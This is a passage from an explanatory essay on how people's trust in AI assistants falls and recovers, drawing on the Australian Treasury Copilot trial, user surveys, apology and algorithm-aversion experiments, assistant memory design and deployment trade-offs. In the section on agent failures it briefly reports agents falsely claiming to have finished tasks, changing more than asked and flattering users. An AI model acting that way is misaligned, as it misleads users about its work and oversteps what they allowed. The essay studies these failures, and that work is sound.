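| Fifth | 68 | 40% | 27 | 41 |

The share of light users rose from 24% to 40%, not because there were more of them but because far fewer respondents were using Copilot every week. Some of the missing weekly users may have cut back, and others may have stopped answering surveys. The evaluators also suspect a bias in the other direction, because the trial's coordinators thought that people with bad experiences had stopped reading messages about the trial. If so, the surveys missed some of the people who gave up.

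Meanwhile, the share of staff using Copilot at least four or five times a week stayed between 26% and 31%, so the decline was among people who had been using it one to three times a week. If the surveys are reliable, staff were splitting into a steady group of heavy users and a growing group who hardly used it.

Most participants who kept using Copilot used it for fairly simple work. They found it good for summarising documents and writing up meetings, but poor for complex tasks. One participant wrote that obvious errors in a few early tests had reduced their confidence in using it "for this purpose", which sounds more like distrust of Copilot for one kind of task than a rejection of the whole assistant.

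### Was it the errors?

Small failures helped discourage staff at the Treasury. Copilot invented information, attributed statements to the wrong people and gave inconsistent answers. Staff had to check its work, which sometimes took longer than doing the task themselves. At least three other things also discouraged them.

The first was high expectations. The volunteers probably included many people who already liked AI, and 79% of those who answered the first survey had at least a little experience with it in their private lives. The Treasury's recruitment material also mentioned that Copilot used the same technology as ChatGPT. The same error could therefore have disappointed these volunteers more than colleagues who expected little.

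The Treasury also limited Copilot's access to the internet for security reasons, and staff found it difficult to use across several programs or large numbers of files. Some said that ChatGPT, or their own unrestricted copy of Copilot, worked better. A user who sees only a poor answer can't easily tell whether the cause is the model or her employer's security settings.

Staff also wanted more training. One said that after working out how Copilot could save time, they had no time left to do the work. A Microsoft representative had told the Treasury that learning to use it well could take up to 12 weeks, nearly the length of the trial. The share of staff who felt at least fairly competent did rise from 30% to 48%.

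The evaluation can't show how much each cause contributed, because everyone had the same product, restrictions and basic training, and there was no comparison group. The causes also reinforced one another, because someone with little training is more likely to write a poor request and get a poor answer, and someone who expected ChatGPT is more likely to give up at that point.

Giving up Copilot didn't necessarily mean giving up AI. Staff who had used ChatGPT at home were comparing Copilot with another assistant as well as with doing the work by hand. Their next-best option was better than manual work, so they could reasonably leave sooner.

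Light use could also be worthwhile. The evaluators calculated that a licence would pay for itself if a mid-level employee moved about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work. Someone who used Copilot only to write up one long meeting a week might manage that, though time spent learning the tool and checking its output would reduce the gain.

### Wanting to keep an assistant and using it

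Results from the wider Australian government trial look much more favourable. The Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinated it, reports that 86% of participants wanted to keep using Copilot. More than 2,000 people from over 50 agencies contributed to that evaluation. The Treasury also took part in the trial, but started later and ran its own evaluation.

Not everyone who wanted to keep Copilot used it much. Only one in three participants used it daily, and the agency describes overall use as moderate. Employees don't pay for their licences, so someone who has given up on Copilot for spreadsheets can still want it for meeting notes. Asking people whether they want to continue shows whether they have abandoned the assistant, but reveals little about how many tasks they no longer use it for.

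Many people also dropped out between the two surveys, with 1,556 responding before the trial and 831 after it. If the 86% refers to those 831, it represents about 715 people. In the unlikely case that all 725 who dropped out wanted to stop, the true figure would be 46%. It is probably much closer to 86%, but the survey data aren't enough to determine how close.

Of the participants who had received at least three forms of training, 75% were confident in their ability to use Copilot, compared with 47% of those who had received only one. Keen users may have sought out more training, so this difference doesn't show how much training would have helped the discouraged staff at the Treasury.

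### Losing trust in a chatbot and staying

Surveys of chatbot users also find more lost trust than lost use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports how invented answers had affected users in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Trust hadn't changed for 49%, had fallen slightly for 20% and had fallen a great deal for 31%. Only a few described using ChatGPT less, for instance by going back to Google for facts. Another user said the experience had made them suspicious, but they used it as much as before.

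The survey didn't require people to answer its open questions, so others may have cut back without mentioning it. The figures for lost trust are also uncertain, because some participants hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one, and apparently lost trust while filling it in. One of them wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT altogether. Unchanged trust is also hard to interpret, since some people had been sceptical from the start.

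About one in nine users said they adjusted their trust to the situation, which let them keep using the assistant. One trusted an answer completely when it was "ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when it had to be right. This makes more sense as a rule about when to act on an answer without checking than as an estimate of accuracy, because an answer doesn't become less accurate when more depends on it.

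Five of the 192 people surveyed had never used such a chatbot. Their reasons included distrust, not knowing about chatbots, and wanting to think for themselves. So we can't assume that everyone who doesn't use an assistant was put off by its errors.

### Supervising instead of leaving

An AI agent is an assistant that carries out a task in several steps, such as changing a program or sorting a mailbox, rather than only answering a question. Its failures can have serious consequences, so users might abandon it sooner. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what users do after such failures. It uses Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring instructions, running on without making progress or falsely claiming to have done something.

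They then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read about five kinds of failure, said which ones they had experienced, and rated how serious each was and how likely they would be to delegate to an agent in future. Of the 365 ratings, 187 were for failures the person had experienced.

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points. Mittal and colleagues compare this with a known pattern in research on risk, in which people give a danger more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience.

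If that explanation is right, news stories about agents may put people off more than using one does. But nearly everyone in the study used agents often, and someone who had stopped after a bad failure would have been unlikely to take part. The scenarios may also have been worse than the failures people had experienced. The result is good evidence that many users keep using agents after failures, but it only weakly supports the idea that failures make people more tolerant.

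Experienced users often changed how they worked with the agent. When an agent changed more than it should have, one participant discarded its work and redid the fix by hand. Afterwards, they gave the agent clearer limits and inspected its changes instead of trusting its summary. They rated the failure only slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again.

The most common longer-term measure that experienced users described was changing the instructions (36%). Others included restricting what the agent could do and checking more of its work. These users still used the assistant for the same tasks but relied on it less at each step, a change that counting users or tasks would not reveal.

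Supervision takes time, and one Reddit user complained that watching over an agent took several times as long as doing the work alone. When supervision takes that long, the agent is no longer worth using for that task, even if the user catches every error.

### Why can use rise while trust falls?

Programmers are the clearest example of people using AI tools more while trusting them less. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them every year. Its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024. In 2025 it was about 78%, based on figures from The Decoder, and 47% used the tools daily. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives a similar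 summary of the results.

One explanation is that a programmer doesn't need to trust code very much to benefit from it. Suppose a piece of code takes 60 minutes to write by hand. Asking the assistant takes 5 minutes and checking its answer takes 10. If the answer is wrong, the programmer notices and writes the code by hand after all. The assistant saves time on average when

chance that it is right > (time to ask + time to check) ÷ time to do it by hand

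Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code and 15 minutes to check the assistant's version, and writes it herself if that version is wrong. Using the assistant saves her time on average if its code is right more than 15/60, or 25%, of the time. If she expects 60% of its answers to be right, the task would take her 39 minutes on average instead of 60. She could honestly say that she doesn't trust the code and still use the assistant every day. But if checking took 40 minutes, the threshold would be about 67%, and she would do better to write the code herself.

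Many programmers seem to keep using the assistant but check its work. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that agents are among the main tools developers use to write and test code, but that developers still rely on manual checks to decide what goes into the finished product. The Decoder reports that most developers spent more time fixing AI-generated code than they had expected, and that they often found it almost right but not quite.

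Most people can't test a tax answer the way a programmer can test code, by running it. If checking the answer means reading the official instructions anyway, asking the assistant first saves little. A programmer who trusts an assistant equally on both subjects could therefore keep using it for code but stop asking it about tax.

Alternatively, the group of users may have changed without anyone losing trust. If 62 of 100 programmers use AI and 31 of those trust it, trust among users is 50%. If 16 more start using it over the next year, perhaps because their colleagues do, and only 2 of them trust it, trust among users falls to 42% (33 of 78), although nobody has changed their mind. This would matter less if non-users had also answered the question about trust.

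People may also be giving AI harder work. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues studied, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over 18 months, while problems such as continuing to run without making progress became more common. The researchers suggest that models got better at following instructions and users responded by delegating larger tasks. If so, a programmer might see as many failures as before from a much better assistant because she is giving it larger tasks.

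The surveys are an imperfect record of change. Our World in Data points out that respondents are not a random sample, since frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to take part. They also aren't necessarily the same people each year. In the Stack Overflow (2026) survey, which had 30,903 responses, the question about use changed from AI tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents in the person's role at work, so its figures for use can't be compared directly with those of 2025.

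ADTmag (2026) reports that 87% of respondents to the 2025 survey were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents. Someone can have this concern and still trust an agent with most tasks.

### What could usage logs show?

Nearly all this evidence is self-reported, and people forget failures. When Mittal and colleagues first asked their 73 participants to describe a failure without prompting, only 36 described a specific one that fitted the researchers' definition. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across all 23 kinds of failure, how often people recalled a failure had no detectable relationship to how many had experienced it.

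A log would record each request without relying on memory, including requests from people who ignore surveys. Researchers could use logs to check the pattern that Baughan and colleagues describe by comparing how long users take to try something similar after a failed request and after a successful one. They could also check whether users' other requests continued as usual. At the Treasury, logs could have shown whether people were using Copilot less or only answering fewer surveys.

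Rare topics would be a problem. If someone's questions about a topic arrive at random and she would normally ask *n* in some period, the chance that she asks none is

*e*<sup>−*n*</sup>

A user who asks about tax twice a year on average has a 37% chance of asking nothing for six months even if her trust hasn't changed. That chance falls to 5% only after about 18 months. For someone who asks about spreadsheet formulas three times a week, it falls to 5% after one week. In practice, tax questions cluster around deadlines, so researchers would have to compare whole tax seasons.

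Logs also give little evidence of why people stop. They can't show whether someone asking about taxes stopped because she got a bad answer, finished her return or hired an accountant. Copilot's log couldn't distinguish a Treasury employee who moved to ChatGPT from one who went back to working without an assistant. Researchers would also need to know which answers had failed and which failures the user had noticed, but in most failed conversations the user doesn't react to the failure.

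Interviews could fill some of these gaps if researchers held them soon after a user dropped a topic, while she still remembered why. That would be practical for spreadsheet formulas, but with tax it might take a year and a half of logs to tell that she had dropped the topic.

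## What restores trust, and does it help if the assistant remembers?

Suppose the tax user had complained about the outdated limit instead of leaving. The assistant would probably have apologised, and it might also have explained the mistake or promised to use the new limit in future. Other remedies go beyond words by giving the user some control over the result or showing her that the answers have improved. In the running estimate from earlier, only good answers add to *a*, so an apology would have to restore trust some other way, perhaps by leading her to give the failure less weight.

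### Which apologies do people prefer?

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 online participants three short conversations between a chatbot and an invented user, Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking. In another, it cited a nonexistent article on mindfulness. In the third, Alice said she liked solving problems and working in teams, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching, and she asked whether it would have told a boy the same thing.

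For each mistake, participants compared three apologies, two at a time. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, such as overlooking the time zone, and the empathic one acknowledged the trouble the mistake could cause. The same correction followed all three.

| Mistake | Order of preference | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All |
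| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |

About half the participants who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Of those who rejected one, 12% thought the chatbot was making excuses or shifting the blame. This was a particular problem with the career advice, where the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data. Some participants preferred rote apologies, mostly because they liked a short, direct reply.

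An explanation can also improve the user's mental model. If the explanation is that the chatbot overlooked a time zone, Alice knows to check times when she travels and has little reason to doubt its other answers. The explanation for the invented article was that the chatbot generates text from patterns without checking it. That applies to everything it writes, so it doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

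The researchers wrote these explanations themselves. A real assistant generates an explanation much as it generates an answer, so the explanation can also be wrong. The assistant might tell the tax user that it had confused two deductions when in fact its information was a year old. She would then check for the wrong kind of error.

The experiment shows which apologies people like, but not whether any of them restores trust. Participants never saw a version without an apology, and every conversation ended with the error corrected and Alice satisfied. Liking an apology may also be only weakly related to whether people rely on the chatbot later. One participant said they wouldn't be angry about the invented article, but probably wouldn't use the chatbot again because they would expect another mistake.

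### Does it help to accept the blame?

*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) compared four simulated voice assistants that apologised for a mistake with one that didn't. Each of the 37 participants, whose average age was 22, shopped online with all five. Every assistant misunderstood one ambiguous word, such as "bow" (a hair bow or an archery bow), and got it right on the second try. The four that apologised did so either seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or put it on the engineers. The fifth only suggested trying again.

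The assistant that apologised seriously and took the blame scored 4.26 out of 5 for likeability. The one that didn't apologise scored 3.81, and the three that apologised with a joke or an excuse scored between 3.49 and 3.68. The joke or excuse seems to have cancelled any benefit of apologising.

Even the best apology did not clearly make people more willing to use the assistant again, though with 37 participants the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The only significant difference in willingness was between the assistant that didn't apologise, which scored 3.81, and the one that seriously blamed the engineers, which scored 3.24, so a bad apology could do harm.

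The apologies also differed in how much useful information they contained. When the assistant took the blame, it explained that it sometimes had difficulty with words that sound the same, so a user could check the basket after ordering a bow. When it blamed the engineers, it said they must have made an error in last night's update, and such an error could affect anything. Participants may therefore have been responding to the more useful explanation as well as to the acceptance of blame.

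Other experiments don't support a general rule that machines should take the blame. Mahmood and colleagues describe one in which accepting responsibility worked better for an AI presented as human-like, while a machine-like AI lost less trust if it partly blamed outside causes. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which blaming outside causes was the most effective explanation. *Addressing Consumer Needs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 5,894 consumer reviews and a survey about voice assistants, and found that people were more satisfied when a company's response suited the kind of failure.

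Companies can also offer compensation. In another experiment that Mahmood and colleagues describe, a robot brought the wrong drink and then either apologised with an explanation or offered a free drink. The free drink did more for people's satisfaction with the service, but the apology did more for their willingness to return. Satisfaction straight after a failure may therefore be a poor guide to whether a user will come back.

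### What happens after the third mistake?

An apology may sound less convincing each time the assistant repeats it. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises, depending on the group. According to *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news release about the experiment, 240 people took part and the robot made three mistakes.

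None of the four responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after repeated mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials were consistently the worst. The first three restored people's belief in the robot's benevolence, but not in its ability or integrity. Ability matters most to someone deciding whether to ask an assistant about tax.

Robert suggests that the results support the saying "three strikes and you're out". However, the robot always made three mistakes, so the results can't show whether the limit is two, three or five. *When Robots Say No* also points out that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover.

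Full recovery of trust might not have been reasonable anyway. In the running estimate, a fair-minded user who starts at 80% trust needs twelve successes to make up for three failures, whatever the robot says. If an apology immediately restored her belief in the robot's ability but the robot hadn't improved, she would rely on it too much.

Promises carry an extra risk because the user can see whether the machine keeps them. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. They also cite evidence that people trust a robot more if it tries to repair its mistake, even imperfectly, than if it does nothing.

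### Letting people change the answer

Users may tolerate an imperfect machine more readily if they can overrule it. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict how well 20 high school students had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They were told that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

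Participants then chose between their own forecasts and the model's. If they chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could make limited changes. The table shows how many chose the model in a laboratory study with 288 people and an online study with 816.

| Changes allowed | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
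| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

People liked being allowed to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles almost as much as being allowed to adjust them by up to 10, although 2 percentiles is tiny compared with the model's average error. Those with the 2-percentile limit changed the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. People who could make changes also predicted more accurately than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

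Control seems to have affected reliance more than trust. In these two studies, people given control were more willing to use the model, but the groups did not differ notably in their confidence in it or their estimates of its accuracy.

These participants chose before seeing any results. A third study, with 818 people, tested whether the benefit lasted after people had experienced the model's errors. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned their average error, and then picked a method for ten more. Of those who had been required to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, nearly three-quarters now chose to adjust them. Most of the others also kept using the model in some form.

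Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also made some people more willing to let it decide alone. In the second round, 30% of those who had this control in the first round let the model decide alone, compared with 12% of those who did not. Part of this gap may instead have arisen because the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had seen only the model's errors and may have overestimated their own forecasting ability.

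Limited control over the model's forecasts went with smaller errors than full control. In the second round, people who could adjust the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who could change them freely and 24.5 for those who relied only on themselves. Participants had chosen these methods, so the groups may have differed in skill, but people who could change the forecasts freely did move further from the model's forecasts.

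People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust, whether the forecasts come from an algorithm or a person. In a further experiment, letting people make small changes raised the share using an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share using another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. What people can change may also matter. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* reports that letting people adjust an algorithm's results reduced aversion more than letting them influence its inputs.

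An assistant's users can already edit a letter or a formula as much as they like, which may be one reason they keep asking for drafts they don't fully trust. Editing helps less with tax questions, because someone who doesn't know the right limit can't correct a wrong one. The forecasters, by contrast, could always adjust a number, with or without good reason.

### Watching the machine improve

People may also lose trust in a machine because they assume it will keep making the same mistakes. Berger et al. (2021), in *Algorithm Aversion and Demonstrating the Ability to Learn*, tested whether visible improvement would help. Their 452 participants played a call-centre manager and estimated the number of calls in a day from facts such as the day of the week and recent sales. They did eight practice rounds, then a ninth in which accuracy affected their pay.

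Some participants received advice in every round, from either an "industry expert" or "prediction software". They saw the true number after each practice round, so they could judge the advice. One version of the advisor was off by roughly 5% or 6% throughout, while the other's error fell from 12% in the first round to less than 5% in the eighth. A third group practised alone and received advice only in the ninth round.

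The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice in the last round.

| Advisor | No experience of it | Saw steady errors | Saw errors shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 75% | 40% | 64% |
| Human expert | 58% | 64% | 55% |

People who had watched the software improve relied on it significantly more than those who had watched it make steady errors, even though the improving version's average error was slightly larger and the two versions were about equally accurate by the eighth round. Participants seem to have responded to the trend, which the running estimate ignores. Expecting further improvement would be a sensible reason to rely on the advice.

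People who saw the software make steady errors relied on it 35 points less than people who had no experience of it. Those who saw it improve relied on it 11 points less, so improvement seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the loss. But nobody in the experiment lost trust in software that wasn't improving and then watched it get better, as the tax user would have to.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found across seven studies that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Walsh, in *Building Trust with the Algorithms in Our Lives*, describes one of these experiments, in which people chose either a psychologist or an algorithm to assess someone's personality. Without further information, 25% chose the algorithm. When they saw that both had improved from 60% to 80% correct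 over a year, 66% chose it.

Those figures also showed people that the algorithm was as accurate as the psychologist, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm's learning from the effect of people knowing its accuracy. Berger et al. handled this better by giving both versions of the software the same final accuracy. Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, also found that people's preference for humans shrank when both the human and the AI had improved. Their 905 participants judged work in fields including tattoo design and law.

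*Preventing algorithm aversion*, which covers five studies with 1,167 participants, reports that merely labeling an algorithm as "learning" made people use it more in financial and medical tasks. Such a label could mislead users of an AI assistant, though. It might mean that the developer trains better models from time to time, while a user might think the assistant will remember what she told it yesterday.

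The experiments on chatbot apologies, shopping assistants, adjustable forecasts and call-centre advice all took their measurements in a single session, so none tested whether trust was still higher a week later. By then a user will probably have started a new conversation, and whether her correction still has any effect depends on the assistant's memory.

### How an assistant remembers

*Assistant memory* is information that an assistant stores from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. It is usually separate from the language model, which doesn't change during a conversation. The program sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one, so a correction normally stays available until the conversation ends. A new conversation starts without information from the earlier one unless the program has stored some of it and adds it back.

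Depending on the product, the program may store a short note (such as "files taxes jointly"), a summary of a conversation, or the whole transcript. Some systems also infer things the user never stated. Ashktorab and colleagues describe a "Generalized User Model", which uses a person's activity on a computer to generate statements about their behaviour, knowledge and preferences, each with a level of confidence. For example, it might infer from activity in several programs that someone is preparing for a wedding.

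A few notes can go into every conversation, but the program has to search a large store for the relevant ones. One common method converts each note and each request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program picks the notes closest to the request and adds them to the text the model receives. The model may follow a note, ignore it or misapply it.

Many products let users read and delete saved notes or switch memory off. Users can find it harder to see what the program has inferred, or which notes influenced a particular answer. Even after a user deletes a note, the program could find the same information again if it also searches old conversations.

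### One correction, two sessions

Suppose last year's limit was $3,000 and this year's is $3,200. The tax user points out the error in her first session, and the assistant uses $3,200 for the rest of that session. The table shows what could happen in the next one.

| Case | What the program stores | What happens in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | A week later, the assistant says $3,000 again |
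| Correct memory | "The limit for 2026 is $3,200" | A week later, it correctly says $3,200 |
| Outdated memory | "The limit is $3,200" | A year later, it says $3,200, but the limit is now $3,350 |

Without memory, the assistant cannot keep a promise to use the new limit in future conversations. If it made one, the user now sees it repeat a mistake it has already apologised for. She may not know that the program stored nothing, and could conclude that it cannot learn about tax.

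The correct note fixes the answer only for this limit. If the model's tax information is a year old, the next limit she asks about will probably be wrong too. Other users will still get the $3,000 answer, because the correction is stored only for her.

The outdated note, which differs from the correct one only in leaving out the year, could cause an error even after the developer has fixed the original fault. A newer model that would otherwise give next year's limit correctly might still answer $3,200 because of the note.

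A note can also be wrong from the start. If the user had misread her form and "corrected" a right answer, the program might have stored her mistake. She would be unlikely to notice, because later answers would agree with what she already believed.

### Do remembered corrections prevent repeat failures?

A correction prevents a repeat only if the program saves it, the program finds it when it matters, and the model follows it. If the chances of these are *s*, *r* and *u*, the chance that everything works is

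*s* × *r* × *u*

Suppose a memory system has three parts that each work 90% of the time and fail independently. All three would then work together only about 73% of the time, so a memory can let many errors through even when each part is quite reliable.

Error rates also differ between users, which the average doesn't show. Suppose someone's spreadsheet program requires semicolons in formulas, and the assistant always uses commas unless a note says otherwise. She corrects it once and then asks for 12 formulas over the next month, each in a new conversation. If the assistant failed to save the correction, which happens to one user in ten, all 12 formulas would be wrong and she would think the memory was useless. If it did save the correction, only about 2 would be wrong and she would think the memory worked well.

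A correction about semicolons is worth remembering because it stays true and the user needs it often. The same goes for a nut allergy or a preferred unit of measurement. A tax limit expires within a year, and she may ask about it only once or twice in that time. Memory should therefore prevent more failures caused by not knowing the user than failures caused by outdated facts about the world.

Memory can prevent a failure without restoring trust. Someone who has stopped asking about tax won't see the corrected answer, however well the memory works. Even a user who keeps asking may not realise that a formula worked because the assistant remembered something she said a month ago. People could see the software improve in the call-centre experiment, whereas memory's contribution is often invisible.

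### Does a repeated error cost more if the assistant should have remembered?

Some people already expect a single correction to be enough. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked about the wrong booking time, one participant thought the example should teach the AI not to make the same mistake again. Telling users the assistant has saved their correction would presumably strengthen that expectation, and they might treat the message as a promise.

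A user who corrects an error has good reason to lose more trust if it comes back. Suppose she thinks an assistant with a good memory would repeat a corrected error 5% of the time, and one with a bad memory 60% of the time. A repeat is then 12 times as likely from the assistant with the bad memory, which makes it strong evidence that hers has one. If she already knew that the assistant had no memory, she would expect the repeat and learn almost nothing from it.

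The evidence from robots is indirect and mixed. The broken promise that Tabatabaei and colleagues describe fits the idea, but in their small experiment, repeating one fault did no detectably greater damage than three different faults. Neither result shows how people react when an assistant forgets a correction it claimed to have saved.

Researchers could have users correct an error, tell half of them that the assistant had saved the correction, and repeat the error for everyone a week later. Asking users how much they trusted the assistant before and after the repeat would show whether the message made them lose more trust. Following the same users for another few months would show whether the difference lasted.

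### Do stored mistakes spread to later sessions?

A stored mistake can affect any later conversation in which the program retrieves it. We can infer this from how memory works, but not how often it happens in the assistants people use. One mistake can also affect several topics. Suppose the program has a note that the tax user is self-employed, which was true until she took a salaried job in June. If it adds that note to her questions about tax, pensions and health insurance, all three answers could be wrong.

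The user would see three separate failures and might conclude that the assistant is bad at all three subjects, when one outdated sentence caused them all. Without memory, the assistant might have asked about her job or given a general answer that covered both cases.

Inferences carry a further risk because the user never stated them and may not think to check them. Ashktorab and colleagues warn that chatbots' tendency to flatter could make it harder for the chatbots to track what users really think. If a user politely accepts an answer she doesn't like, an assistant that stores preferences might record that she liked it and give her more of the same.

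The user can find such errors in a list of saved notes, but she has to suspect the memory first. It would help more if each answer showed which notes the assistant had used. The tax user could then see "self-employed" beside the wrong pension answer, delete the note and ask again. If the new answer was right, she would know that the assistant had been wrong about her job and not necessarily about pensions.

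## How should an assistant be deployed when its reliability varies by topic?

The company that made the tax user's assistant could have launched it for recipes and formulas but not tax. That would have spared her two bad answers but denied other people some good ones. The right choice depends partly on how good the tax answers are and partly on whether the bad ones lead people to stop using the assistant for other topics.

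### Is a weak topic worth launching?

Suppose users ask an assistant for 1,000 recipes a month and it gets 95% right. If the company also let it answer tax questions, users would ask 200 a month and it would get 60% right. Count each success as +1 for the user and each failure as −1. Recipes then score 950 − 50 = 900 a month, and tax questions would add 120 − 80 = 40.

Each 1% drop in recipe use caused by tax failures takes 9 away from that gain of 40, so launching tax does more harm than good if recipe use falls by more than about 4.4% (40 ÷ 900). That would happen if one user in 22 gave up the assistant altogether. The next table shows how the result changes with the harm done by a failure.

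| Cost of a failure | Value of recipes | Value of tax | Loss of recipe use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 925 | 80 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 900 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 1.25 | 887.5 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 875 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 850 | −40 | Not worth launching |

If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, an assistant has to succeed more than 90% of the time on a topic to do more good than harm there, even if no user ever leaves.

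Losses can also build up. If tax failures reduced recipe use by 1% each month, it would be down 4.9% after five months. From then on, the launch would lose more each month than it gained, even if people kept asking about tax as often as before. The experiments described earlier show that distrust can spread between topics, but none measured how much regular use a real assistant loses that way, so a company can't look up whether its own figure is nearer 1% or 10%.

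### Declining some questions

Users can ask a general assistant tax questions even if it doesn't support them, so leaving tax out means refusing to answer. Refusals also annoy people. If each refusal reduces the assistant's value to users by 0.1, declining all 200 questions reduces it by 20 a month, and launching tax is worthwhile unless it drives away more than 6.7% of recipe use.

Declining only the hard questions could work better. Suppose half the tax questions are simple and the assistant gets 90% of them right, while the other half are complicated and it gets 30% right. The simple half is worth 80 and the complicated half −40. Answering only the simple half would double the topic's value from 40 to 80. Even a filter that sorted only 80% of questions correctly would raise the value to 56, before subtracting anything for refusals.

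The filter is difficult to build, and having the assistant rate its own confidence and decline when unsure may not work. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots judged how urgently people needed psychiatric help and rated their confidence each time. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 cases, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency, so declining when unsure would not have prevented any of those 23 errors.

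### Customer service and the cost of a handover

In customer service, the company can pass a question to a person instead of declining it. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers. Half said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, but 87% considered access to a human essential.

Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that from 1 January 2027 companies in California must provide customers with a human agent within 15 minutes of a request or schedule one within a business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes the duty a little more loosely, as trying to reach a person within 15 minutes or calling back. Under either description, companies will need staff for the topics on which their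 chatbots fail.

A company still has to decide when the assistant should hand over to staff. For example, a retailer that gets 200 refund disputes a month might have a chatbot that tracks parcels well but resolves only 60% of disputes. Its staff resolve 95%, at a cost of 0.5 per dispute on the same scale as before.

| Policy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only | 120 − 80 | 40 |
| Staff only | 190 − 10 − 100 | 80 |
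| Chatbot first, then staff for its 80 failures | 120 + 76 − 4 − 40 | 152, minus the cost of the failed attempts |

Trying the chatbot first is best if the burden of each failed attempt on the customer is less than 0.9. That burden depends heavily on how the handover works. *「また同じ説明か」* (roughly, "Explaining it all again?"), a 2026 trade article from TechTargetジャパン, describes how the context of a conversation disappears when a chatbot passes a customer to a human operator. Its headline figure is that half of consumers give up. If customers have to repeat everything, the retailer may do better to send refund disputes straight to its staff.

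The figure of 152 also holds only if customers recognise every failure and ask for a person. If the assistant wrongly refuses a customer a refund and she accepts the refusal, she never reaches the staff, and the retailer may record her dispute as resolved.

### Preparing users for errors

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested whether a few seconds of preparation could make people more tolerant of an assistant's mistakes. The assistant highlighted meeting requests in emails and offered to add them to a calendar. In a pretest, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to ensure that it fell short of expectations.

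Participants were prepared in three ways. A gauge showed that the assistant was 50% accurate. A table gave examples of how the assistant judged different sentences. A slider let participants choose between fewer highlights, which missed some requests, and more highlights, which included some false alarms.

The first experiment tested whether the preparation changed expectations. Among the 116 people included in the analysis, those who saw the gauge expected the assistant to be right 68% of the time, even though the gauge read 50%. Those who didn't see it expected 79%.

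In the second experiment, 325 people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. Two versions of the assistant each made ten errors, but one mostly missed requests and the other mostly raised false alarms. Afterwards, participants rated the assistant's accuracy and answered questions about how useful and annoying it was and whether they would use it. Kocielnik and colleagues averaged those answers into an acceptance score out of 7.

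| Version | Perceived accuracy | Acceptance, unprepared | Acceptance, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight missed requests, two false alarms | 58% | 4.56 | 5.23 |
| Two missed requests, eight false alarms | 71% | 6.02 | 5.57 |

Preparation raised acceptance only for the version that disappointed people. The difference in the second row was not statistically significant. The unprepared groups had only 23 and 21 people, and the session took about ten minutes, so the experiment can't show whether preparation keeps people using an assistant for months.

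The difference between the two versions is probably as useful for a company to know about as the effect of preparation. Participants could ignore a false highlight at a glance, but after a missed request they had to schedule the meeting by hand. A company can sometimes choose which errors its assistant makes, and users seem to mind errors less when they are easy to recover from. One unnecessary question about the tax user's circumstances would have been much less trouble for her than six paragraphs about somebody else's.

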